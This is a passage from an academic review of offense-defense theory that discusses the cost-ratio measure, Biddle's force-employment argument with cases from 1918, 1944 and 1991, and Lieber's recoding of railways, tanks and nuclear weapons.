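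A good deal of evidence supports them. Trenches had protected Petersburg, Virginia, from the Union army for more than nine months in 1864–65. An Ottoman force dug in at Plevna held up a Russian invasion for five months in 1877. In 1904 the Japanese lost tens of thousands of soldiers attacking the Russian defenses of Port Arthur. The Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch had used similar evidence in the 1890s to predict that rifle fire would drive armies into trenches and that a war between the great powers would be long and ruinous. In a 1905 memorandum, the German general Alfred von Schlieffen set out an attack on France through Belgium that called for more army corps than Germany had.

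Other evidence favored the offense. Bismarck's wars had been short. The Japanese eventually took Port Arthur, and in early 1905 they drove a slightly larger Russian army out of its positions at Mukden. Many European officers concluded that determined infantry could still win if they accepted the losses. The Balkan states then defeated the Ottoman Empire in a few months in 1912–13. Bloch is also easy to remember because he turned out to be right. A fair test of what people could have known would have to count the forecasters who looked at the same wars and got it wrong.

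An honest analyst in 1913 might therefore have put the cost ratio anywhere from about 1 to well above 2. That range is too wide to predict four years of deadlock. But Germany had no large numerical advantage over the French, British and Belgian armies combined, so even a ratio slightly above 1 would have made a quick German victory unlikely. Glaser and Kaufmann have a strong case on the narrower point that the generals could have known their plans depended on the most favorable reading of mixed evidence.

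Later research has questioned whether Germany's leaders were mistaken. In a 2007 article, the political scientist Keir Lieber argued that they expected a long and costly war and chose it anyway. Jack Snyder, whose work had blamed a bias toward attack in Europe's armies, disputed this. In *Correspondence* (2008), Snyder and Lieber debated what the newer histories meant for offense-defense theory. If Lieber is right, the case supports Glaser and Kaufmann by showing that leaders could judge the balance beforehand, but it can no longer serve as the theory's best-known example of a war caused by misjudging it.

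### Objections in print, 1998–1999

Glaser, Goddard and colleagues argued over the cost ratio in *Correspondence* (1998), a set of letters that also attacked Van Evera's broader definition. Lynn-Jones summarizes two complaints from Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard. One is that Glaser and Kaufmann ignore interaction effects, or how a weapon's contribution depends on what else is on the battlefield. The other is that their ratio mixes the offense-defense balance with power and skill.

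Some invented numbers show how weapons can interact. Suppose the balance is 3 when neither side has tanks or anti-tank guns. Tanks alone reduce it to 1.5. Anti-tank guns alone leave it at 3, because there are no tanks to shoot at. With both weapons in use, the balance is 2.5. Anti-tank guns therefore help defenders by raising the balance 1 point if the enemy has tanks, but make no difference otherwise.

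This objection barely weakens the ratio as a measure of a whole situation. A combat model contains both weapons, and under the optimality assumption each side chooses its forces with the other's in mind. The value of 2.5 is valid however the analyst divides responsibility for it between the weapons. Interaction is a bigger problem for the advancing/stationary test, which judges technologies one at a time. A ranking of single weapons by how much they favor defense would be correct only for the mix of weapons the coder assumed.

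The charge that the ratio includes military power carries weight because Glaser and Kaufmann let force size affect it. If two rivals both double their armies, their relative strength stays the same, but the denser front may make attack more expensive and raise the ratio. The reply is that power, in this theory, means one side's resources compared with the other's, while force size means the scale on which both are armed. This distinction is sound, but it means that Y/X has no fixed value for a given set of weapons, so an analyst has to specify how large X is.

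The optimality assumption answers the objection about skill in principle, but it makes the balance harder to measure. Every record of a past battle reflects the skill of the people who fought it. To remove that influence, an analyst has to know how well the armies could have fought, which historical records don't show. Biddle's rival theory would soon treat the way armies fight as central to the balance instead of something to remove from it.

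James Davis's letter addressed the relation between the actual balance and the one leaders perceived. The cost ratio measures only the actual balance. Glaser and Kaufmann defend the theory as structural, meaning that it explains a state's behavior by the constraints and opportunities it actually faces, leaving misperception aside. To explain a particular decision for war, a scholar would still need the leaders' own estimate of Y/X, and leaders rarely made one.

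In *Must War Find a Way?*, Betts (1999) reviewed the book from which Van Evera had drawn his article. According to Lynn-Jones, Betts called Van Evera's version of the balance a "gross megavariable" that blurred the balance with relative power. Glaser and Kaufmann are less open to this charge because they leave out alliances and keep relative resources separate. But their ratio still combines weapons, terrain and patriotism in one number. Two pairs of states could both score 3, one because of a mountain range and the other because of machine guns, so a scholar could not tell from the score what effect the weapons had. To find that out, the scholar would have to vary the technology in the model while holding the terrain fixed.

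### Doubts about net assessment

If net assessments are unreliable, a ratio built from them will be unreliable too. Eliot Cohen, an American military historian and strategist, had already questioned such assessments in *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988). He criticized the optimistic studies of the European front, including Posen's, arguing that they gave too little weight to things that are hard to measure, such as surprise, strategy and the politics of an alliance under attack.

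Cohen's criticism matters more when a model is used to predict the outcome of a war than when it is used to compare two periods. Surprise and poor coordination between allies could have decided whether NATO survived an attack in 1985, but they affect a comparison less if the analyst treats them the same way in both periods. Leaving factors out can still bias the comparison, because a model without surprise will understate the effect of any technology that makes surprise easier.

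The Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Cohen a new case. NIPP (2024), an American policy institute, reprinted parts of the report he wrote about it with the historian Phillips O'Brien. O'Brien writes in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that leading experts, who were very sure of themselves, greatly overestimated Russia's forces, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively and predicted a quick, decisive war. The mistake had consequences, since some had argued for years against sending Ukraine important weapons because they thought it would lose before the weapons could help.

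Some of this failure came from poor skill, which does not affect the cost ratio. In a discussion recounted by CNAS (2022), a research institute in Washington, analysts pointed to falsified reports within the Russian forces and an initial war plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine. The plan also did not give the invasion a single commander. Glaser and Kaufmann's method would assume the best available Russian plan, so even a correct ratio could mislead anyone who used it to forecast the war.

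The misjudgment of Ukrainian resistance is more troubling for Glaser and Kaufmann, because how hard people will fight for their own country is one of their five factors, and it was apparently among the things experts got wrong. An analyst who underestimated Ukrainian nationalism in February 2022 would have calculated too low a value for Y, however good the rest of the model was. The experts also had far better information about both armies than any historian has about the armies of 1650.

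### What remains of a code for an era

Glaser and Kaufmann take pairs of states as their unit, and so give up most of what earlier coders had tried to provide. The five great powers of Europe in 1900 formed ten pairs and had twenty balances, because either state in a pair could be the attacker. Each balance could change with a new fortress or railway, and its value also depended on the attacker's territorial goal.

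An average would hide the balances that matter most, which are the ones that favor attack. Suppose sixteen of the twenty balances stood at 3 and four at 0.8. The average is 2.56, which a coder would call defense-dominant, but a state looking for an easy conquest would look at the four at 0.8. Weighting the pairs by how likely they were to fight would help, but it would be circular, because the ease of conquest is supposed to explain which pairs fight.

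The dispute between Van Evera and Fearon also looks different by this measure. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Fearon counts that as a sign of strong offense, and Van Evera explains it largely by the neutrality of other powers. Glaser and Kaufmann would leave the other powers out. They would also have to set aside Prussia's better staff work, which they count as skill, and assume that Austria had armed its infantry with breech-loading rifles like Prussia's, since the technology was available. They would then estimate the cost of invading Bohemia against a well-armed and well-led Austrian army. That cost might have been high, in which case they would class the two states as a defense-dominant pair despite Prussia's quick victory.

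Lynn-Jones considers the method complex but manageable for pairs of states, and thinks it may help explain arms races, deterrence and the likelihood of war between them. He thinks it is much less useful for explaining how often wars occur across a whole system, how tightly alliances form or how many states survive, which were among the main things offense-defense theory was supposed to explain.

Glaser and Kaufmann allow one code for the whole system only when a single factor has such an extreme value in every pair of states that it can outweigh all the local differences. Their example is nuclear weapons. Even that code would cover only the pairs in which the attacked state could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and in most pairs since 1945 neither state has had them.

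## 2001: Biddle argues that tactics decide the balance

Glaser and Kaufmann kept military skill out of their ratio by assuming that both sides fight as well as their weapons allow. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist and defense analyst, thought the way armies fight was too important to leave out. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, Biddle (2001) argued that the offense-defense balance depends mainly on both sides' strategic and tactical choices, while most scholars had concentrated on technology. If Biddle is right, a coder cannot tell from an era's weapons alone whether attacking was easy.

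Biddle calls these choices force employment, meaning the tactics and doctrine by which armies use their forces, as distinct from their numbers and equipment. In a 1989 survey of military writing, Biddle found three recurring explanations of offensive strength. Some writers looked at how many of an army's weapons were offensive. Others compared the number of attackers with that of defenders, or with the length of the front. The rest looked at how the two sides used their forces. They thought that a deep defense with counterattacks was strong, while a shallow, passive one gave attackers an opening.

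The emphasis on how weapons are used is at least as old as Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In Biddle's summary, Clausewitz called defense the stronger form of war, but only if the defender waits for the attacker to weaken and then strikes back. An advancing army weakens as it leaves garrisons behind and stretches its supply lines, until it can barely hold what it has taken. Antoine-Henri Jomini, who served on Napoleon's side for much of the same period, thought attackers almost always had the advantage in a single operation because they could mass their troops at the decisive point. The two men had seen the same muskets and cannon in use, so a closer study of the weapons would not have settled their disagreement.

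### How armies survive modern firepower

In his 2004 book, *Military Power*, Biddle calls the most effective methods of force employment the "modern system." By 1914, rifles, machine guns and artillery could quickly kill troops who crossed open ground in large groups. During the First World War, armies worked out how to move and fight while giving the enemy fewer targets.

Attackers use cover, such as ditches, woods and folds in the ground, and spread out so that one shell hits fewer people. A long line of soldiers cannot fit into a ditch, so commanders divide their troops into small groups and let junior leaders choose the route. While some groups move, others use suppressive fire, shooting at the defenders to make them keep their heads down. Infantry, artillery and tanks also protect one another. Tanks can destroy machine-gun positions, while infantry deals with anti-tank guns hidden in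 hedges.

Tactics can greatly reduce an attacker's losses. Suppose 40 soldiers walk across 400 meters of open ground at 100 meters a minute. Each is exposed to the defenders' fire for four minutes, for a total of 160 soldier-minutes. If a sunken lane hides them until the last 100 meters, the total falls to 40. If suppressive fire also silences half the defenders' guns, the danger is equivalent to 20 soldier-minutes of exposure to all the guns, and the attackers should lose about an eighth as many people to the same weapons.

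If the defenders' guns have twice the range, the soldiers in the open have to cross 800 meters under fire, and their exposure doubles to 320 soldier-minutes. The soldiers in the lane are still hidden until the last 100 meters, so their exposure stays at 20 soldier-minutes. A coder who asked only whether longer range favors defense would reach a different answer for each group.

Defenders also use cover and concealment, but they need depth and reserves. Depth means spreading positions far back from the front, and reserves are troops kept out of the first fight so they can move to wherever the enemy attacks. The attacker chooses where to attack and can mass troops there in advance, so the defender needs time to respond.

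If twelve divisions defending a 60-kilometer front all occupy a belt four kilometers deep, attackers who advance four kilometers a day break through after one day and find no organized defense behind it. If six divisions instead occupy a zone twelve kilometers deep and six wait in reserve, the front is thinner, and the attackers may advance five kilometers a day. But if the reserves arrive at the end of the second day, they stop the attackers ten kilometers in, before the attackers break through. The defender has the same divisions and weapons in both cases and only deploys them differently.

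Biddle argues in *Military Power* that weapons since 1918 have become much deadlier to exposed troops but only somewhat deadlier to well-hidden ones. He therefore expects new technology to widen the gap between armies that use the modern system and armies that don't, whereas conventional offense-defense theory predicts that a new weapon will shift the advantage toward attackers or defenders in general.

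In Biddle's definition, an army has more offensive capability if it can destroy a larger defending force over more territory, with fewer losses and in less time. These measures are more informative than a record of who won, but they can conflict. An army that gains 50 kilometers and suffers 200,000 casualties has not clearly done better or worse than one that gains ten kilometers and suffers 10,000. Unlike the cost ratio, Biddle's definition does not combine the measures into one number.

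### The German attack of March 1918

In the 2001 article, Biddle tested the theory and reported that it outperformed the orthodox view. The 2004 book combines case studies of three campaigns with statistical tests and a computer simulation. He had already published the simulation in a 1996 article on the Gulf War, "Victory Misunderstood."

*Military Power* first examines Operation Michael, which Germany launched against the British on the Somme on March 21, 1918. Biddle treats it as a critical case, where the rival theories ought to do well, so their failure counts heavily against them. Both armies relied mainly on infantry and artillery, and the Germans had few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers. A coder who judged by weapons and numbers would have expected the defense to hold.

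The Allied offensive on the Somme in 1916 shows why. The British and French shelled the German positions for a week, which gave the defenders ample warning. Many British soldiers then crossed open ground in lines, and the British army suffered about 57,000 casualties on the first day. After four and a half months, the Allies had advanced about ten kilometers at the deepest point.

In 1918 the Germans bombarded the British for only about five hours. Their gunners had calculated the range beforehand, so they did not need trial shots that would have given the attack away. They fired at British guns and headquarters as well as trenches. Small groups of infantry followed close behind the shellfire and went around strongpoints, leaving them for the troops behind to surround and capture.

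The British had planned a defense in depth, but many of their rear positions were unfinished. Much of the infantry stood near the front, within easy range of the German guns, and too few troops were in reserve. On the first day the Germans took about as much ground as the Allies had gained in the entire 1916 battle. Within about two weeks they had advanced up to 65 kilometers.

Fog and German numbers may also have contributed, and *Military Power* considers both. Thick fog hid the attackers on the first morning, which helps explain how they got through the forward positions but is a weaker explanation for an advance that lasted two weeks. The Germans also heavily outnumbered the British where they attacked, but the Allies had heavily outnumbered the Germans at the start of the 1916 battle and still had not broken through.

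The weapons of 1916 and 1918 were similar, but the Germans of 1918 had more light machine guns and used gas shells more than the attackers of 1916. On the morning of July 15, 1918, however, the Germans used the same kinds of weapons in two attacks, one on each side of the French city of Reims. To the east, the French had left their front trenches almost empty and put their main line several kilometers back, so much of the German bombardment fell on deserted ground. The French stopped that attack within a day. To the west, where more defenders stood close to the Marne, the Germans crossed the river and gained about six kilometers. The ground and the defending units also differed between the two attacks.

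Michael also shows why the level of war matters, since a coder could call the attack a tactical success and a strategic failure. The Germans broke through the British positions but failed to turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory. Their infantry was exhausted and had outrun its guns and supplies, while Allied reserves arrived by train. Germany asked for an armistice that autumn.

### Operation Goodwood

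The second case, Operation Goodwood, reverses the first. From July 18 to 20, 1944, three British armored divisions attacked German positions near Caen in Normandy, after more than 2,000 aircraft had bombed the defenders. The British gained only about eleven kilometers, and the Germans knocked out several hundred of their tanks. A coder who thought tanks and aircraft favor offense would have expected a breakthrough, especially since the British also had far more troops.

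*Military Power* attributes the failure to how both sides fought. The British tanks advanced on a narrow front, exposed and with little infantry support. The Germans had hidden their guns, spread their positions over a great depth and kept large reserves.

Some historians credit better German tanks instead, and others argue that the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, never intended to break through. Biddle rejects both explanations. Montgomery's aim matters for coding the battle because an attack meant only to keep German armor away from the Americans could succeed without gaining much ground. It matters less if the coder looks at losses, since whatever his aim, the British lost several hundred tanks to gain eleven kilometers, which is a heavy loss for that much ground.

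Only the attacker used the modern system well in Michael, and only the defender did in Goodwood. Neither campaign shows whether attacking is easy when both sides fight well, which is what Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to measure.

### The Gulf War and the simulation

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait with very few losses. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, wrote that forecasters had expected a one-sided victory, and that some had used Israel's 1967 victory as a model. The Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's. Many people concluded that new American technology had revolutionized war.

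Biddle used Janus, a computer simulation of combat, to separate the effects of technology from those of skill. He recreated the battle of 73 Easting, in which American troops attacked prepared Iraqi positions, and changed one thing at a time. In Janus, every soldier performs to American standards unless the user adds mistakes. Biddle added two mistakes that the Iraqis had made in the real battle. They had prepared their positions poorly, and they had too little warning that the Americans were coming.

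When Biddle kept these mistakes but gave the Americans older technology, their losses rose to about ten times the real figure. *Military Power* reports that American losses also rose sharply when he kept the modern technology but removed the Iraqi mistakes. Biddle concluded that the very low losses required both advanced weapons and an enemy that made serious errors.

Technology mattered more in the simulation than the claim that tactics mainly determine the balance might suggest. Better technology reduced American losses by about 90 percent against defenders who made these mistakes, but by much less against defenders who made none. A coder judging how far the technology favored attackers would therefore need to know whether the defenders would make these mistakes.

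The version without mistakes also changed more than two details of the Iraqi defense. Because of how Janus works, that version modeled the Iraqis as being as skilled as the Americans but armed with Iraqi weapons, so the experiment compares the real Iraqi army with a far better one. Biddle acknowledged this and argued that small improvements would have helped the Iraqis little, since modern weapons leave defenders little room for error. Like any simulation, the experiment also depends on the equations that determine who sees and hits whom.

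### An argument over two battles

Daryl Press, another political scientist, thought the Coalition would have won just as decisively with either its superior skill or its superior technology alone. He used one battle to support each half of this claim.

The first was at Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Press took this as evidence that skill was enough. Biddle replied that the Marines had been defending, while in most of its ground combat the Coalition attacked prepared positions. Skilled defenders had often stopped attacks with few losses. In 1973, for example, an Israeli force had repelled an Iraqi armored division without losing anyone. The Marines also counterattacked, but they struck Iraqis who were moving or assembling in the open.

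Press's other example was the battle of Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at American M1 tanks from close range and did little damage. Press concluded that even skilled defenders could not have stopped the M1. Biddle answered that the Iraqis, though close, were unskilled. At least 76 Iraqi T-72 tanks fired from stationary positions at fully exposed targets and scored between four and eleven hits. They still knocked out four M1s, whose side and rear armor was much thinner than their front armor. Better gunners trained to wait for shots from the side might have destroyed many more.

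Press was also trying to explain why the war was so one-sided, and he put Israel's 1967 victory in the same category, whereas Biddle was trying to explain why the Coalition's losses were so much lower than Israel's had been. Biddle's evidence on losses is strong, but it doesn't rule out Press's view that the Coalition would have won easily with older weapons. A coder who records only whether the attacker took the territory might therefore side with Press, while one who records losses would have reason to side with Biddle.

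Among other critics, Thomas Keaney emphasized air power, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that Coalition forces had a much better picture of the battlefield. Both explanations are relevant to the Marines, who had older ground equipment but attacked under the protection of advanced aircraft. A coder who looked only at their tanks would underestimate the technology helping them.

### The statistical evidence

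*Military Power* also tests rival theories on large collections of wars and battles. If the stronger side usually wins, measures of strength should predict the winner well. Biddle compared countries' economic output, population, military spending and troop numbers, using data from the Correlates of War project, a historical database. These measures predicted victory little better than chance, though the data leave out disputes in which the weaker state gave in without fighting. Measures of technological sophistication were only weakly related to the results of battles. Biddle found that his theory fit the statistical evidence better than theories based on numbers or technology.

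This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the side with better weapons to win, but offense-defense theory is a different claim. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle separates two kinds of theory about technology. In systemic theories, a weapon helps attackers or defenders everywhere, as when machine guns strengthened defense. In dyadic theories, the country with better weapons has an advantage whether it attacks or defends. If countries with better tanks often lose, that counts against the dyadic theory, but tanks might still make attacking easier when both sides have them.

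Force employment is harder to code for hundreds of battles than population or military spending. A researcher has to decide whether positions were deep enough or troops dispersed enough, and someone who knows who won may be more likely to call the winner's tactics good. Case studies allow a closer look, but they cover few battles. The Dupuy Institute notes that Biddle himself observed that predictions based on force employment had a poor record. He thought the idea needed a more precise theory and tried to provide one.

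Reviewers generally took the book seriously. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called it a major contribution and complained that political scientists often use power as a concept without examining where it comes from. Another review, *Military Power* (2005), summarized Biddle as claiming that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. That claim is weaker than calling force employment the main cause, and it fits the Gulf War simulation better, since a change in technology or in Iraqi performance could greatly raise American losses.

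Biddle limits his theory in *Military Power* to fairly intense land wars over territory. Hiding in folds of the ground and trading territory for time have no close equivalent at sea, and guerrillas avoid holding a continuous front. Evidence from Operations Michael and Goodwood is therefore of little use for coding naval weapons or guerrilla war.

### Whether Biddle refutes the cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann could accept every fact in these cases, but they would count German tactics and British mistakes in 1918 as differences in skill. The invented cost ratios below show how their measure relates to Biddle's argument. All four ratios describe the same two countries with the same weapons, and a higher ratio favors defense.

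| | Deep, hidden defense with reserves | Shallow, exposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers use cover and suppressive fire** | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| **Attackers advance in the open** | 6 | 2 |

Glaser and Kaufmann would report 2.5, the value when both sides fight well. Michael resembles the case at 0.8, and Goodwood resembles the case at 6. Biddle's evidence shows that the cost ratio can be a poor forecast. In this example, an attacker with twice the defender's resources would fail against a well-run defense but easily defeat a badly arranged one. The evidence does not refute the ratio as a definition, because neither result shows that 2.5 is wrong.

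Whether tactics belong in the offense-defense balance depends partly on the tactic. By Fearon's test, a method that improves an army's attack and defense equally makes the army more powerful without changing the balance. Good marksmanship is probably one such method. A shallow defense does change the balance, because it makes a country easier to invade without making its own army worse at attacking. Excluding all tactical choices as "skill" would therefore leave out some that change the balance.

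The three campaigns can't show how often armies fail to make the best use of their weapons. Biddle chose them because they were useful tests, and at least one side fought badly in each. The obstacles *Military Power* describes are better evidence that the problem is common. A government may refuse to give up land for a deeper defense. An authoritarian ruler may not want junior officers to act on their own. Conscripts who serve briefly may never learn complicated tactics, and class or ethnic divisions can make commanders reluctant to trust their subordinates.

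These obstacles affect some countries more than others and can last for decades. Assuming that every army fights well would therefore make some countries look consistently harder to conquer than they are. An analyst could partly correct for this by studying how an army trains and how much freedom it gives junior officers. That would make the estimate more useful to a neighbor worried about invasion, but it would no longer isolate the effect of technology.

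The tactics of 1918 raise the same difficulty as Napoleon's corps system, because no army had mastered them in 1914. A coder who counts a method only once armies know it would code the same rifles and machine guns differently in 1918 than in 1914.

### Codes that depend on use

Anyone coding a technology therefore needs to specify how both sides use it. For tanks, a coder could record one judgment for attacks supported by infantry and artillery, and another for tanks advancing alone. For each judgment, the coder would also need to specify whether the defenders had depth, concealment and reserves. A coder who needs a single value can use the one for two skilled armies, as Glaser and Kaufmann do, but should report how much it changes when one side fights badly.

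Conditional codes could also remove some apparent disagreements between coders. One scholar might call tanks offensive because of Germany's victory over France in 1940, while another calls them defensive because German armor and anti-tank guns stopped the British at Goodwood. Both battles fall within 1930–1945, which most of Levy's authorities called offense-dominant. The scholars may agree about each battle and disagree only about which is typical. The same problem arises with Frederick and Napoleon, whose successes owed more to their methods than to new weapons.

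However, conditions also make it easier to protect a code from contrary evidence. If attackers with a supposedly offensive weapon fail, a coder can reply that they used it badly. To prevent this, coders need to define good use before they know who won. They could set a minimum depth for the defense or a minimum share of troops in reserve, then ask someone who hasn't seen the result to judge whether each army met the standard.

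Biddle accepts that a technology could be so powerful that its effect would not depend on tactics in this way. According to *Military Power*, it would have to reliably find and destroy even well-hidden targets in any terrain. In 2004 he saw no sign that such a weapon was close.

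## 2000 to 2010: technologies and eras coded again

Biddle judged weapons by how armies use them in battle. Keir Lieber also asked whether beliefs about weapons lead governments to start wars. His *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines four changes since 1850: the spread of railways, the improvement of rifles and artillery, the tank, and nuclear weapons. His book *War and the Engineers* (2005) covers the same four. Lieber later questioned whether Germany's leaders had misjudged the war of 1914.

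Lieber tested what he called the "core" version of offense-defense theory, which counts only technology. Its usual rule is that inventions favor offense if they increase mobility and defense if they increase firepower, so railways and tanks should favor offense, and better guns and nuclear weapons should favor defense. Blagden explains that some scholars prefer this version because technology is the one factor that every version of the theory includes and, unlike geography, it can affect all states at once. A longer list of factors also makes it easier to find one that fits any result.

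Lieber thought the rule was weak because both sides need mobility and firepower. Attackers need mobility to mass their troops and exploit a breakthrough, while defenders need it to reinforce a threatened point, retreat in good order and counterattack. Firepower slows an attack, but it also helps attackers break through before reserves arrive. One side could still gain more from mobility or firepower than the other, and Lieber himself concluded that technology can occasionally favor one side.

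### Railways

Scholars call railways offensive mainly because of how Prussia used them. In 1866 Prussia used five lines to bring its armies to the Austrian frontier, while Austria depended on a single line north from Vienna. In 1870 the German states carried about 460,000 soldiers to the French border by rail in eighteen days, before France had finished assembling its own army. *A War of Position* (Policy Tensor, 2026) credits railways with making a war of rapid decision possible and describes the 1870 campaign as the model for Germany's later war plans.

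But the trains carried the Prussians only as far as the border. They marched from there, and their supplies depended on railway lines that the enemy could block or destroy. The French fortress of Toul blocked the main line toward Paris until September 23, 1870, and by then German troops had already marched to the capital and surrounded it.

The case for coding railways as defensive rests on the campaigns of 1914. The German armies on the right wing had to march through Belgium and northern France, where retreating troops had damaged the railways. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, still had working lines behind him and used them to move troops from the eastern frontier to the area around Paris. Those troops helped stop the Germans on the Marne in September. In East Prussia, the Germans were the defenders, and they sent a corps by rail to the flank of an invading Russian army and destroyed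 that army at Tannenberg.

A railway can favor the defender once an invasion has begun. Suppose invaders are 160 kilometers from a capital and march 20 kilometers a day, arriving in eight days. The defender's reserves are 400 kilometers away. On foot they would need twenty days and come too late, but by train they might need three, including loading and unloading. The invaders cannot match that speed until their engineers have repaired the track behind them.

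The two codes therefore apply to different stages of a war. Before the armies meet, railways help whichever side mobilizes faster, but during an invasion they usually help the side fighting on its own network.

Even the Prussian victories are uncertain evidence for coding railways as offensive. Fearon includes the railways of the 1860s among innovations that one state learned to exploit before its rivals, and warns against mistaking such a lead for a change in the offense-defense balance. France declared war in 1870 and had planned to invade Germany. German trains helped prevent that invasion by bringing a larger army to the border first, then helped Germany invade France. Railways made Prussia stronger in both defense and attack, so its victories alone cannot show that railways helped attackers more.

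### Tanks

The offensive code for tanks comes mostly from 1940, when Germany defeated France in six weeks. Most of the authorities Levy cites thought offense had the advantage in these years, and they often gave tanks as a reason. But Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks, and France alone had more than 3,000. If tanks by themselves favored attackers, France and Britain also had the means to attack.

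The armies differed more in how they organized their tanks. German armored divisions included infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with the tanks, while France divided many of its tanks among infantry units. Britain also experimented with armored warfare between the wars, but unlike Germany's innovation, Britain's did not make its army more effective. Kuo (2021) points out that the British built brigades almost entirely out of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from other troops, and that these brigades performed poorly.

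Supporters of a defensive code cite the fighting after opponents had learned to fight tanks. In July 1943 the Germans attacked at Kursk with many of their best armored divisions. The Soviets expected the attack and had prepared minefields and several belts of anti-tank defenses. The Germans advanced about 15 kilometers in the north and 35 in the south, and gave up the offensive within two weeks.

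The rest of 1943–45 is harder to classify. In the summer of 1944, Soviet armored forces advanced several hundred kilometers through Belarus in about two months, but they had several times as many tanks as the Germans facing them. By Glaser and Kaufmann's measure, an attacker with four times the defender's resources should succeed even if the cost ratio is 3, which is a clear defensive advantage. The Soviet advance is therefore compatible with coding the period as either offense- or defense-dominant.

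Fearon's example of tanks on a front that seemed to favor defense is the Cold War front in Germany, where the two sides were more evenly matched. But they never fought there, so this evidence consists only of forecasts.

Lieber's point that defenders need mobility too suggests how tanks might lose their offensive advantage even if the tanks themselves don't change. A breakthrough succeeds only if the attackers move deep into the enemy's territory before reserves can close the gap. Suppose attackers need three days to reach the enemy's headquarters and supply depots. The attack succeeds if the defender's reserves walk and need five days to arrive, but it might fail if they also have tanks and trucks and can arrive in two. Germany had an advantage in 1940 partly because French commanders responded too slowly to use the mobility they had.

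Under Fearon's test, a coder would also have to ask whether the German armored divisions would have been just as effective if France had attacked first. Fearon would let the scholar's purpose decide which tactics to assume. A scholar studying whether Germany could conquer France in 1940 would assume the doctrines the armies had that year, while one studying the effect of tanks in general would assume the best available doctrines on both sides.

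Terrain and later inventions can also change how a technology is coded. Blagden notes that tanks could not operate well in deserts until their engines had adequate sand filters, which opened new ground to armored attacks. Portable anti-tank weapons later made farmland, once ideal for tanks, less favorable to them.

### Nuclear weapons

As Levy had pointed out, whether nuclear weapons are coded as offensive or defensive depends on whether the balance refers to protecting a population or conquering a rival. If it refers to protecting a population, they are overwhelmingly offensive, because even if a defender intercepts 95 percent of 1,000 warheads, 50 still arrive.

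Most offense-defense theorists use the second test and call nuclear weapons defensive. Van Evera thinks they have made conquest among great powers virtually impossible. Glaser wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals that could survive an attack, which produced clear defense dominance. In Lynn-Jones's summary, the threat of retaliation lets even a fairly weak state deter a much stronger one. Mearsheimer and Shimshoni doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful concept, but they accept that nuclear deterrence gives defenders a large advantage. Betts disputes the defensive label.

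The historical evidence for a defensive code is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, as the theory predicts. But Lynn-Jones points out that they ran a vigorous arms race, which should have been unnecessary if both were safe from conquest. He also mentions the many wars involving smaller states, but these are weaker evidence against the code because in most of them at least one side had no nuclear weapons.

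One explanation for the arms race is that neither superpower could be sure its arsenal would survive. Lieber and Daryl Press, who had argued with Biddle about the Gulf War, have studied counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of them. The remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities, which should deter almost any attacker. If better sensors and more accurate missiles raise that to 99 percent, only two would survive, and an attacker might hope to intercept both. In articles from 2006 and 2017, Lieber and Press argued that such improvements had brought the United States closer than ever to being able to disarm its rivals.

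Blagden uses this research to argue that whether nuclear weapons are coded as favoring offense or defense depends on the year and the pair of states. By 1953 the United States could hope to limit Soviet retaliation by striking first, and its policies became more confrontational. By the later 1960s American leaders had to accept that the Soviet arsenal was too large and well protected for this to work. Geography also affects how easily a state can hide its weapons. Mobile launchers are safer in vast, thinly populated Russia than they would be in Britain. But British submarines can easily reach the deep Atlantic, while Chinese ones have to start from shallow, crowded seas.

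In a footnote, Fearon also raises the possibility that a technology may not be offensive or defensive in itself, because a state may do best to match the other side's deployment, whether offensive or defensive. The invented scores below show how this could work for two states that want only to be safe. In each cell, A's level of security comes first and B's second.

| | B deploys defensively | B deploys offensively |
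|---|---|---|
| **A deploys defensively** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A deploys offensively** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A is safer matching B's deployment, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if B deploys defensively and 2 rather than 1 if B deploys offensively. The two states can therefore remain in either a defensive or an offensive arrangement, although they would prefer the defensive one. A historian who saw only one of these arrangements might conclude that the technology itself favored offense or defense. Fearon suggests that arms control agreements could help states settle on the defensive arrangement.

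### Whether leaders acted on the balance

According to Blagden, Lieber's main finding was that political leaders attacked to improve their state's position against its rivals, not because a new technology had made everyone afraid of being attacked first. Lieber found this in all three cases of great-power aggression he examined closely: Prussia's wars of 1864–71, Germany in 1914, and Germany in 1939. The leaders often attacked even though they expected heavy losses and a real risk of failure.

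Lieber called this pattern "technological opportunism," meaning that states adapt whatever technology they have to the aims they already hold. In the 2000 article he concluded that beliefs about whether technology favored offense or defense had little effect on the likelihood of war. This undermines offense-defense theory because, even if coders agreed on every weapon, their codes would explain very little about when wars begin.

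The military and political findings need to be judged separately. Someone could accept that Germany went to war in 1939 because its leaders chose to for political reasons, and still think that tanks affected how easily Germany conquered France.

Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy, who reviewed *War and the Engineers* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought Lieber mostly succeeded but questioned his separation of equipment from doctrine. Lieber justified the separation partly by arguing that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies quickly learn to make the best use of it. Coletta pointed to a history by Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone, which describes how the German army reorganized and experimented for years between the wars. Some armies manage such changes well before others. Van Evera's measure included doctrine, so Lieber's test of technology alone does not directly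 test Van Evera's theory.

Coletta also doubted that Lieber's preferred explanation, the balance of power, was any easier to measure. A count of troops and tanks leaves out skill, geography and political unity at home, which are much the same factors that make the offense-defense balance hard to code.

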